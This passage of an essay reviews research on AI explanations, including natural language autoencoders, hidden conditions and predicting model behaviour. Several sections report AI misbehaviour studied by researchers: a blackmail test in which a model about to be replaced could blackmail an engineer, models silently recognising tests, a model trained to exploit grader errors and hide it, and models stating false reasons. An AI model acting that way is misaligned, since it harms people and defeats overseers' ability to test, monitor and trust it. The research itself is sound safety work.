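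The third case removes the misleading feature. Two models agree with nature on every input, but only one works internally as nature does. A scientist who has the one that does and reads a faithful explanation of it will believe something true about nature. According to Oh and Jin, she is merely lucky, because with the other model she would have had equally good evidence for something false.

This last step is convincing for claims about internal mechanisms, but less convincing for claims about what depends on what, which Oh and Jin also include. Suppose the model's predictions stay correct even when scientists intervene on its inputs in Woodward's sense, changing one while leaving the other causes alone. Then a faithful account of how the model's output depends on those inputs is also a true account of how the outcome depends on them in nature, whatever happens inside the model. Oh and Jin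 could reply that the model's accuracy under intervention is an extra fact that can't be inferred from its accuracy on ordinary data.

They accept that explanations of a model can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test, as long as the scientists bring in theory or evidence from elsewhere. They also say that a careful scientist would not publish a claim about a mechanism based only on a model and its explanation. They therefore argue against a tempting inference, but they don't measure how many scientists make it.

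### Whether readers notice what is missing

An incomplete explanation would do less harm if people recognised its limits. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They read about a system that judged the risk of chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. About half were shown a decision tree and the rest a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements. Both models are simple enough to explain with perfect accuracy, so any mistakes came from how people read the explanations.

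Each participant saw four explanations: a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall, a map of how the prediction changed with two measurements, a counterfactual, and the model itself. After each one, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could judge the first statement from the explanation. The second sounded relevant, but the explanation gave no basis for judging it, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For example, after seeing the bar chart, participants might read that raising two of the measurements would increase the predicted risk. The chart shows how much each measurement matters, but not whether raising it increases or decreases the predicted risk.

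On the first kind of statement, 85% were right about the map, 68% about the bar chart, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model itself. On the second kind, the best result was 39%, for the counterfactual. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time. People who understood what the explanations contained were no better at noticing what was missing. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who correctly said they couldn't draw one.

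Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are also easier to read too much into. This is plausible, since people did best on the contents of the map and the bar chart, yet these misled them more often than the counterfactual did. But the pattern rests on four explanations, each with its own statements, and some statements may have been more tempting than others.

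*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI (2025)* proposes adding a second explanation to correct what people are likely to infer wrongly from the first. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found that extra explanations may not be enough. They interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Four thought that the sign and size of a feature's SHAP value showed which way to change the feature. This is wrong, because a refused applicant's SHAP values for income and debt were both negative, yet she needed to raise one and lower the other. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones.

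The researchers then showed participants three kinds of explanation side by side. Together these answered every question, but many participants relied on their favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered questions with a more suitable explanation didn't reliably correct participants either, because its answers never covered what was wrong with their first conclusion.

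Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi built a chatbot that tells users why the explanation they have can't answer their question, then gives them one that can. They tested it on 316 people, who saw either SHAP values or curves showing how one person's score would change with each feature. One group had only the explanation and a short note on what it conveyed. A second group could also use a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third could use the full chatbot. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help. For six questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

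| Condition | Correct answers, SHAP values | Correct answers, curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Chatbot that also supplies another explanation | 76.0% | 72.0% |

For SHAP values, the results imply that people recognised an unanswerable question about 37% of the time with the explanation alone, 50% with the first chatbot and 73% with the second. Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to about 80% with either chatbot, so the improvement can't come only from the chatbots teaching people to answer "cannot tell" more often.

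The test favoured the chatbots, though. Xuan and colleagues had given them a list of the misreadings from the interviews, and the final questions covered mostly the same misreadings. Participants with a chatbot also had to ask it at least five questions about each of two practice cases, and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. Participants took the test straight afterwards, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

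The participants in these experiments had to notice that a fact was missing. None was given the kind of fact Günther and colleagues have in mind, such as a limit on how fast a score can change, and asked to use it. An applicant who learned that her score never changes by more than 2.5 points per thousand pounds would still have to work out which applications were safe.

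## Explanations that depend on conditions the user cannot observe

A limit on how fast a score can change is fixed, so a lender could print it in every letter, but other missing facts change from day to day. Suppose a lender raises its threshold from 20 to 24 in any month when it has already lent more than it planned, and tells every refused applicant about this rule. The explanation of a refusal then depends on the threshold in force that day, which the applicant has no way to find out. If she also doesn't know her own score, she can't tell whether the higher threshold stopped her, so she doesn't know whether to wait a month or pay off some debt.

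### Who can see the condition

The company that runs a model can see some conditions that users can't, such as hidden instructions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. It almost always gave an even one, such as 42. The hidden instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and without the formula the model always gave an odd number. A user who saw only the request and the answer might suspect that the model was bad at arithmetic, and she couldn't test the true explanation.

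The number of other people using the service at the same moment can also change an answer. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open language model 1,000 times. They set the model to pick the most probable next word at every step, which should make every answer identical, but they got 80 different answers.

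The answers differed because of rounding. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and the order can change the result because the computer rounds as it goes. With three significant figures, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A small rounding difference can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. When He and colleagues made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

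The even-number result was similarly fragile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it depended on small details of the prompt and the numerical calculation, and that it didn't seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public service. A user who learned the hidden formula and tried it there would probably have concluded, wrongly, that it had no effect on the researchers' copy of the model either.

Normally only the developer can see the training data, and often only the developer has the weights. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or Korean to people who wrote in English. Its training data turned out to include prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with replies still in the original language. A bank that rents such a model could read every conversation and all its own instructions to the model without discovering these mismatched pairs.

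Nobody can directly observe whether a model internally represents its situation as a test. The developer can record every activation, but the activations aren't labelled with what they represent. When researchers refer to a model's "belief" or "awareness" that it is being tested, they can mean just an internal state that carries this information and may affect what the model does. A company can disclose its instructions, log its server load and open its training data to an auditor, but it can't disclose a state it can't directly observe.

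### What knowing the rule is worth

A person may know exactly how a hidden condition affects a model and still make the same decisions as someone who doesn't. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a document is genuine. A hidden condition holds in 80% of cases. The model is right 95% of the time when the condition holds and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The user can follow the model's answer or reverse it.

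Guo and colleagues' definition of decision value, the best average score an ideal user could get from a given signal, shows what each piece of information is worth. Write *Ŷ* for the model's answer and *C* for the hidden condition. A user who knows the rule but not the condition should always follow the model. One who also sees the condition should reverse the answer whenever the condition fails, which makes her right in 60% of those cases:

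$$R(\hat Y)=0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.40=0.84,\qquad R(\hat Y,C)=0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.60=0.88$$

Seeing the condition raises the user's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The rule alone does not help a user who already knew that the model was right 84% of the time, because she follows the model in every case with or without the rule.

She might hope to use a proxy, a visible signal that usually matches the condition. Let *q* be the chance that the signal is right, whether or not the condition holds. If she reverses the model's answer whenever the signal indicates that the condition has failed, her accuracy changes by

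$$0.2q\,(0.60-0.40)-0.8(1-q)(0.95-0.05)=0.04q-0.72(1-q)$$

This is positive only if *q* is above 0.72/0.76, or about 94.7%. Below that, an ideal user ignores the signal, and a real user who trusts it does worse than she would without it. With a signal that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy falls to 80.4%. Out of 1,000 cases, the signal correctly flags 180 failures, and reversing her answers there gains her 36 right answers. It also wrongly flags 80 cases in which the condition held, and reversing her answers there loses her 72.

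False alarms reduce a signal's usefulness more than missed failures do. A signal that detected only half of the failures would still help if it raised a false alarm in fewer than 2.8% of the cases where the condition held.

The threshold also depends on her other options. If she can pass doubtful cases to a colleague who is right 80% of the time, a false alarm lowers her accuracy on that case by 15 points instead of 90, and a correct alarm raises it by 40 instead of 20. The signal is then worth using if it is right more than 60% of the time, and a signal that is right 90% of the time raises her accuracy to 90%. An explanation that depends on a hidden condition is therefore much more useful to someone who can ask for a second opinion.

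The rule would also matter if the condition became rare. If the condition held in only 10% of cases, the model would be right 45.5% of the time, so she should reverse all its answers. But she would need someone to tell her about the change.

### Turning activations into text

A tool that reads a model's activations provides a proxy for what the model internally registers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one called a natural language autoencoder. It has two modules, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes the activations at one point in a text, a list of numbers *h*, and writes a few short paragraphs, *z*. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the numbers. Calling its attempt *ĥ*(*z*), the researchers train both modules to reduce the average squared error:

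$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2,\qquad \text{variance explained}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average list of activations. The fraction of variance explained is 0 for always guessing this average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never had activations as an input. The researchers therefore first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and describe what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this training, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. The researchers then used reinforcement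 learning to give the verbaliser a higher reward for paragraphs that helped the reconstructor, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier style.

The reward does not require the paragraphs to be true. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "test" and "cooking" throughout its paragraphs, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The rebuilt activations and the score would be the same, but the paragraphs would badly mislead a human reader. The same holds for any recoding of the text that the reconstructor can undo.

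The verbaliser's words keep roughly their usual meanings because training starts from a set of descriptions and includes the penalty. In some early runs without the starting descriptions, the output became garbled even as the variance explained went up. But these descriptions are one model's guesses about another's processing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that using them introduces unknown biases.

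The team looked for private codes by shuffling the points in each explanation, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so the wording and order carry little secret information. This check can't rule out a code based on meaning, such as writing about cooking to indicate a test, because it would survive translation. However, the team's other results make such a code unlikely.

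Invented details are a more ordinary problem. In one explanation, the verbaliser quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. In another, it correctly identified the subject as Korean historical records but named a source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of false claims about the text substantial, and it stayed roughly flat during training even as the rebuilt activations improved.

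Most false claims were related to the subject. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring points in the text were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time to see how much the reconstruction depended on them. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

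These figures all concern claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading the input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the same kind of error could affect claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activations don't contain. Researchers who tested whether these autoencoders help predict a model's behaviour found no gain.

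### Unspoken awareness of a test

Developers care about test awareness because they rely on tests to predict how a model will behave in real use. One of Anthropic's simulations tests whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it learns that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the autoencoder's explanations of the model's activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model behaved well only because it had recognised a test, that behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do to a real engineer.

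To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model grade the autoencoder's explanations of 50 random points in each of the model's responses. They counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation, rather than just describing an exam-like format. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

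Ten of the 16 evaluations had signs of awareness in more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those the model never wrote down any suspicion. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, and in 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure for conversations with real users was below 1%.

These percentages depend on the number of points sampled, and they don't measure how strongly or how often the model takes itself to be in a test. If each explanation independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning an evaluation, 26% of responses would contain at least one mention with 50 points sampled, and 70% would with 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the 50-point rule arbitrary and recommend using the percentages only to compare one condition with another.

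They then made three comparisons in which awareness ought to rise or fall:

- Signs of awareness were generally more common in evaluations than in real use. Among 50 real coding sessions, the grader flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- The researchers added to the model's activations a pattern they had obtained by comparing a prompt that described a test with a matched prompt that didn't. Signs of awareness became more common in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the pattern made them less common.
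- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Signs of awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

In the blackmail test, however, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder detected this suspicion. The 50 sampled points were a small part of a response thousands of words long, which explains some of the gap. But even the explanations of points right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Finding no signs of suspicion is therefore weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

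Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test would take less effort, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might work out the answer only when asked, or answer dishonestly.

The need for a tool of this kind is growing as models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 get better at reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but his team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

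The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has found the same trend in the models it tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Testers therefore have very few responses for comparison in which the model didn't suspect a test.

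### When two accounts fit the same evidence

Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a model refrains from blackmail in 98 of 100 tests. It may have recognised every test and behaved well for that reason, or it may have recognised none of them and would behave just as well with a real engineer. Both explanations predict the same 98% rate in further tests, however many are run.

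Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, state the general limit. Let *o* be everything observed and *z* the hidden state. The observations have some distribution *p*(*o*), and an account of the hidden state adds a rule *q*(*z* | *o*) for how likely each hidden state is, given what people saw. Together they give

$$p_q(o,z)=p(o)\,q(z\mid o),\qquad \sum_z p_q(o,z)=p(o)$$

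The probabilities in *q* add up to 1 for each observation, so summing over the hidden states always gives back *p*(*o*). In the blackmail example, the probability of awareness after every good result is 1 on one account and 0 on the other, but both leave the 98% unchanged. Unless something restricts *q*, even someone who knew *p*(*o*) exactly couldn't use it to choose between the two accounts.

Which conditions are observable depends on the observer. The company running the model can see the hidden formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user can't, so the formula belongs to *o* for the company and to *z* for the user. The company can therefore identify a cause that the user can't. Developers can also observe activations and use them to rule out some accounts of test awareness that a user would have to leave open.

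The three comparisons do not exclude every alternative explanation. The activations might only record that a prompt resembles a benchmark, as they might record that it is in French, and this record might have no effect on how the model treats Kyle. Signs of awareness would still be rarer in real use and would still fall when the prompts looked more realistic. Adding a test-related pattern to the activations would still make the verbaliser write about tests. The comparisons therefore fit this explanation as well as the one in which the model's recognition guides its behaviour.

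Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that their autoencoders can detect a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. That conclusion is fair if awareness means that this information is present in the activations, but too strong if it means a state that changes what the model does. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to suppress the state during a test and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

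They ran an experiment of this kind on the hidden reward formula. They edited the explanation the autoencoder gave at the end of the formula so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, then had the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activations at that one point, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit contained no instruction to give odd numbers, so the change in the model's answers is evidence that the activations carried information about the reward and that the model used it.

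Mukundan and colleagues say the limit can be overcome with a justified assumption that excludes some accounts or with a new kind of evidence. One of their examples is an epidemic. To use invented numbers, a thousand reported cases could mean 10,000 infections of which doctors detect a tenth, or 2,000 of which they detect half. Testing a random sample of the population would distinguish between these possibilities, while counting cases for another month would not. They also warn that a method can produce a single account without evidence for it. A training procedure that always yields a single readable explanation has this weakness.

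Sometimes the choice between accounts makes no practical difference. If the user of the yes-or-no model knows only that the hidden condition holds in 70% to 90% of cases, the model's overall accuracy is between 78.5% and 89.5%, and she should follow it anywhere in that range. But the choice matters in the blackmail case, where the two accounts support opposite decisions about whether to trust the model with a real person's email.

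### The reply from science

One could object that this standard would rule out much of science. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to the pull of a planet that nobody had identified. Chemists used atoms to explain reactions long before anyone could image one. If those were good explanations, an explanation that cites a model's unobserved belief could be good too.

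Le Verrier calculated where the unknown planet should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position on the first night he looked. Le Verrier later explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by an unseen planet closer to the sun. Astronomers searched for this planet, which they called Vulcan, for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the orbit without it. Both explanations fitted the irregularities that had prompted them, but only the first also led to a successful prediction of where astronomers would see a new planet.

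Scientists found evidence for atoms in a similar way, without seeing them directly. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a fixed quantity of matter from several unrelated phenomena, including the jittering of tiny particles in water. The estimates agreed closely, which would have been very unlikely if molecules did not exist.

An explanation that appeals to something unobservable succeeds, then, when it predicts observable facts beyond those it was introduced to explain, and when its rivals predict something different. The explanation of the Russian replies met this standard. The autoencoder's output referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They found the same early references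 to the language of the reply in four other conversations, each with a different language. They therefore suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The autoencoder had no part in creating those examples, so finding them was independent evidence for the explanation.

Agreement between two methods is weaker support when both read the same activations. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A circuit diagram built from sparse autoencoder features supported the same explanation. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods could miss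 the same things, whereas Perrin's methods had little in common.

Researchers can also hide a condition and test whether a tool reveals it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the model that graded it and to conceal this. An AI auditor without access to the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other tools. So the explanations can reveal a hidden condition, though most attempts failed. Explanations from an autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on a later layer of the same model never mentioned the motive.

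The test-awareness explanation led to predictions that could have failed, and the three comparisons confirmed them. But the main rival account predicted the same results, so there is still no decisive evidence for test awareness.

### What a claim about a hidden condition must include

These cases imply that a responsible claim has to name the condition precisely enough for someone to check whether it held. It also has to identify who can check, because the company may be able to see a condition that the user cannot. It needs an observable consequence, since otherwise no evidence could count against it. It should also state what nobody has tested, because explanations that fit every test so far may predict different results in the next case.

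| Condition in the claim | Who can check it | Observable consequence | What remains to be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions rewarded even numbers | The company running the model | The model gives odd numbers without the formula | Whether the effect occurs with other prompts and settings |
| A busy server changed the order of addition | Whoever runs the server | Answers become identical when the order is fixed | Whether this caused one particular user's answer |
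| The training data contained untranslated replies | The developer | A search of the data finds them | How much of the language switching they caused |
| The model recognised a test | Nobody directly; the developer can look for signs | Signs become rarer as prompts become more realistic | Whether recognition changed the model's behaviour |

Mukundan and colleagues ask for much of this in what they call a Validity Case, a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim on which an institution bases a consequential decision. It must state the assumptions that rule out competing explanations, report any remaining ambiguity, and name who will answer a challenge. If the evidence is too weak, the institution should gather more, narrow its use of the claim, or stop relying on it. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution should also reconsider past decisions.

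For the coding benchmark, a careful statement might read: "On 26% of problems, at least one of 50 sampled explanations of the model's activations referred to an evaluation. Only people with access to those activations can repeat the measurement. Such references tend to be rarer when prompts are more realistic. The measurement does not show whether recognising a test changed the model's code." This is longer than "Claude knew it was being tested", but readers can tell from it what to believe and whom to ask. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on Opus 4.6, but they can examine the method because the researchers released their code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models.

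People affected by a decision have even less chance of checking. Mukundan and colleagues imagine an employer whose model predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. The employer treats a short predicted stay as evidence of poor diligence and rejects an applicant. Staying in a job also depends on pay, managers and other offers, so the prediction could be accurate and the judgement of the applicant's character wrong. She can't observe what the model would have predicted if it had measured diligence, and she can't prove that she is diligent by nature. Mukundan and colleagues therefore argue that the employer must support the claim about diligence or drop it.

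The lender with the changing threshold has an easier task, because it knows which threshold applied. If it prints that threshold and the applicant's score in the letter, she can work out whether waiting a month would be enough.

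## Whether mechanistic tools help their users predict behaviour

An applicant who has a lender's scoring formula can work out her score for any income and debt, and the lender can check her answer by running an application with those figures. Researchers test other explanations in much the same way. They change a model's input, ask someone to predict what the model will do, and compare the prediction with what it does. Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer get such predictions right.

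*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses the model's new answer. She then guesses again with an explanation of the original answer in front of her. The improvement is the explanation's uplift, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes as

$$\text{uplift}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

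The subtraction matters because people can often guess the effect of a change without any help.

People who disagree about what an explanation is can still accept a prediction test as evidence. Woodward holds that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if conditions had been different, and the test measures whether the audience can answer such questions. An ontic theorist would not call an account of a mechanism false because a reader failed to use it. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to make predictions that could fail, and someone who understands a true account of a mechanism should get more of those predictions right. For a pragmatist, predicting the model is another decision task, and the improvement in the audience's predictions is the explanation's behavioural value on that task.

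### Finding behaviour worth explaining

Researchers have usually run such tests on behaviour they planted themselves, for instance by hiding a suggested answer in the prompt, because they then know its cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted behaviour that nobody had planted. They built a system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
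2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to recognise the behaviour in any single answer.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects 30 new answers each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. An AI judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

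A complete investigation costs one or two dollars. In one, someone had asked Google's open model Gemma-3-27B to explain a short animation script. Its function randomNum(max, min) picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than "max" and then adds "min". With the values 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

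Further edits narrowed down the cause. Gemma still made the mistake 93% of the time when the function appeared without the rest of the script, and 73% when a comment explained what the two parameters did. The rate was 57% when the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", and 20% when they were named "range" and "offset". Gemma seems to have relied on names that suggest the two ends of a range, even though it had traced the arithmetic correctly a few lines earlier.

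Karvonen and colleagues turn each investigation into up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was 50 points or more, false if it was 15 or less, and discard anything in between. Renaming the parameters moved the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is labelled true. The false claims are hard to spot, because each describes an edit the agent had thought worth trying. After removing claims that were vague, hard to reproduce or based on several changes at once, the team had 1,294 claims about Gemma left.

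### Three tools that read activations

The main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also call one of three tools up to five times. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. The second, a natural language autoencoder, describes the activations in words. The third, a sparse autoencoder, lists the most active features with their labels.

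Each score below is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

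No tool improved predictions, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, with more tool calls, and after another Claude model spent a night trying to improve each tool's instructions.

The tools did affect the predictors' verdicts. The natural language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. These changes raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true claims from 73% to 63%.

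Two cases show how the autoencoder's descriptions affected Opus's predictions. In the first, Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot write text. The claim being tested was that Gemma would recommend a different program if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions did not mention the difference between programs that can write and programs that can't, so Opus correctly predicted that the recommendation would stay the same. In the second, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were full of famous streamers, one of whom is called xQc. Opus therefore concluded that Gemma had picked a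 celebrity, and it wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Of 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's text stated a causal link for three, or 0.6%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could infer from the conversation. Someone who learns that Gemma's activations carry information about parameter names and about a range of numbers still has to guess whether changing the names would change the range.

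Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not alter them, because altering them comes close to running the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict. Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas features for California ones would have broken this rule. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence against explaining behaviour by reading activations, but much weaker evidence against mechanistic explanation in general. The missing information might be in the weights or the circuits, or in the activations in a form that current tools don't reveal.

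### Training a model to predict itself

The same claims can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed two models, the small open model Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B, their own past conversations and trained them to predict whether a given edit would have changed their behaviour. On new conversations, both models then predicted the effects of edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did. They also got better at a task they had not been trained on, judging whether they would have answered differently without a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)".

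When Llama-3.1-8B had the same training on claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, so this is not evidence that the models can introspect.

The team also trained the models to write full explanations of their behaviour and gave these to five other models, which had to judge the claims. The explanations helped the weakest predictors and misled the strongest. They named specific edits very confidently but were often wrong about their effects. Believing them probably could not make a weak predictor much worse, whereas Opus 4.8 did better by reading the conversation for itself. Without this training, the models' explanations did not help any of the predictors. The explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did help, but they concerned simpler decisions about tables of data.

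### Buying a car by a hidden rule

A tool for looking inside a model is worth having only if it adds to what people can learn by querying the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this on 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, that they had trained to follow hidden rules. In a third of the versions, the rule determined whether to buy a car, given ten facts such as its year, brand, colour and horsepower. In the rest, it determined which films to choose or whether to break a safety policy. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the facts.

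The researchers also controlled what the models said about their decisions. Some models learned to answer only yes or no, some to add the true reason, and others to give a confident false reason that cited only facts the rule ignored.

Suppose a model buys every car with more than 150 horsepower and rejects the rest. A user has seen it buy five powerful red cars and reject five weak blue ones, so she can't tell whether its decisions depend on power or colour. If it outputs "yes, because horsepower is above 150", she learns that they depend on power. If it outputs "yes, because the colour is red", she will wrongly expect it to buy a weak red car. If it gives no reason, she could find out by using a tool that measures how much each fact about a car affects the output.

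Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let *D* be the decisions the user has seen, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new car and *Y* the model's decision about it. Write Acc* for the highest accuracy that anyone could reach with the information in brackets. Then

$$0\le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^*(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

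*I* is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which the tool's output reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. Suppose the user thinks the two rules are equally likely, the model gives no explanation, and the rules disagree about half of all new cars. She is right about the cars on which the rules agree and has to guess about the rest, so her accuracy is 75%. A tool that reveals the rule raises it to 100%. Here *I* is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, so the limit on the gain is 0.42, and the actual gain is 0.25. If the model has already given her an explanation that she knows to be honest, *I* is zero and no tool can improve her predictions.

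The limit applies to an ideal user, like the one in Guo and colleagues' theorems, but a real user may still gain from a tool that shows her something she has overlooked.

In the experiment, GPT-5.1 was given ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one kind of extra information, and proposed a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new cases. The tools included relevance patching, which is related to the gradient and scores how much each fact contributed to the output, and the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the words they are closest to. The table gives accuracy in per cent, plus or minus about two points.

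| Extra information | Model gives no reason | Model gives true reason | Model gives false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

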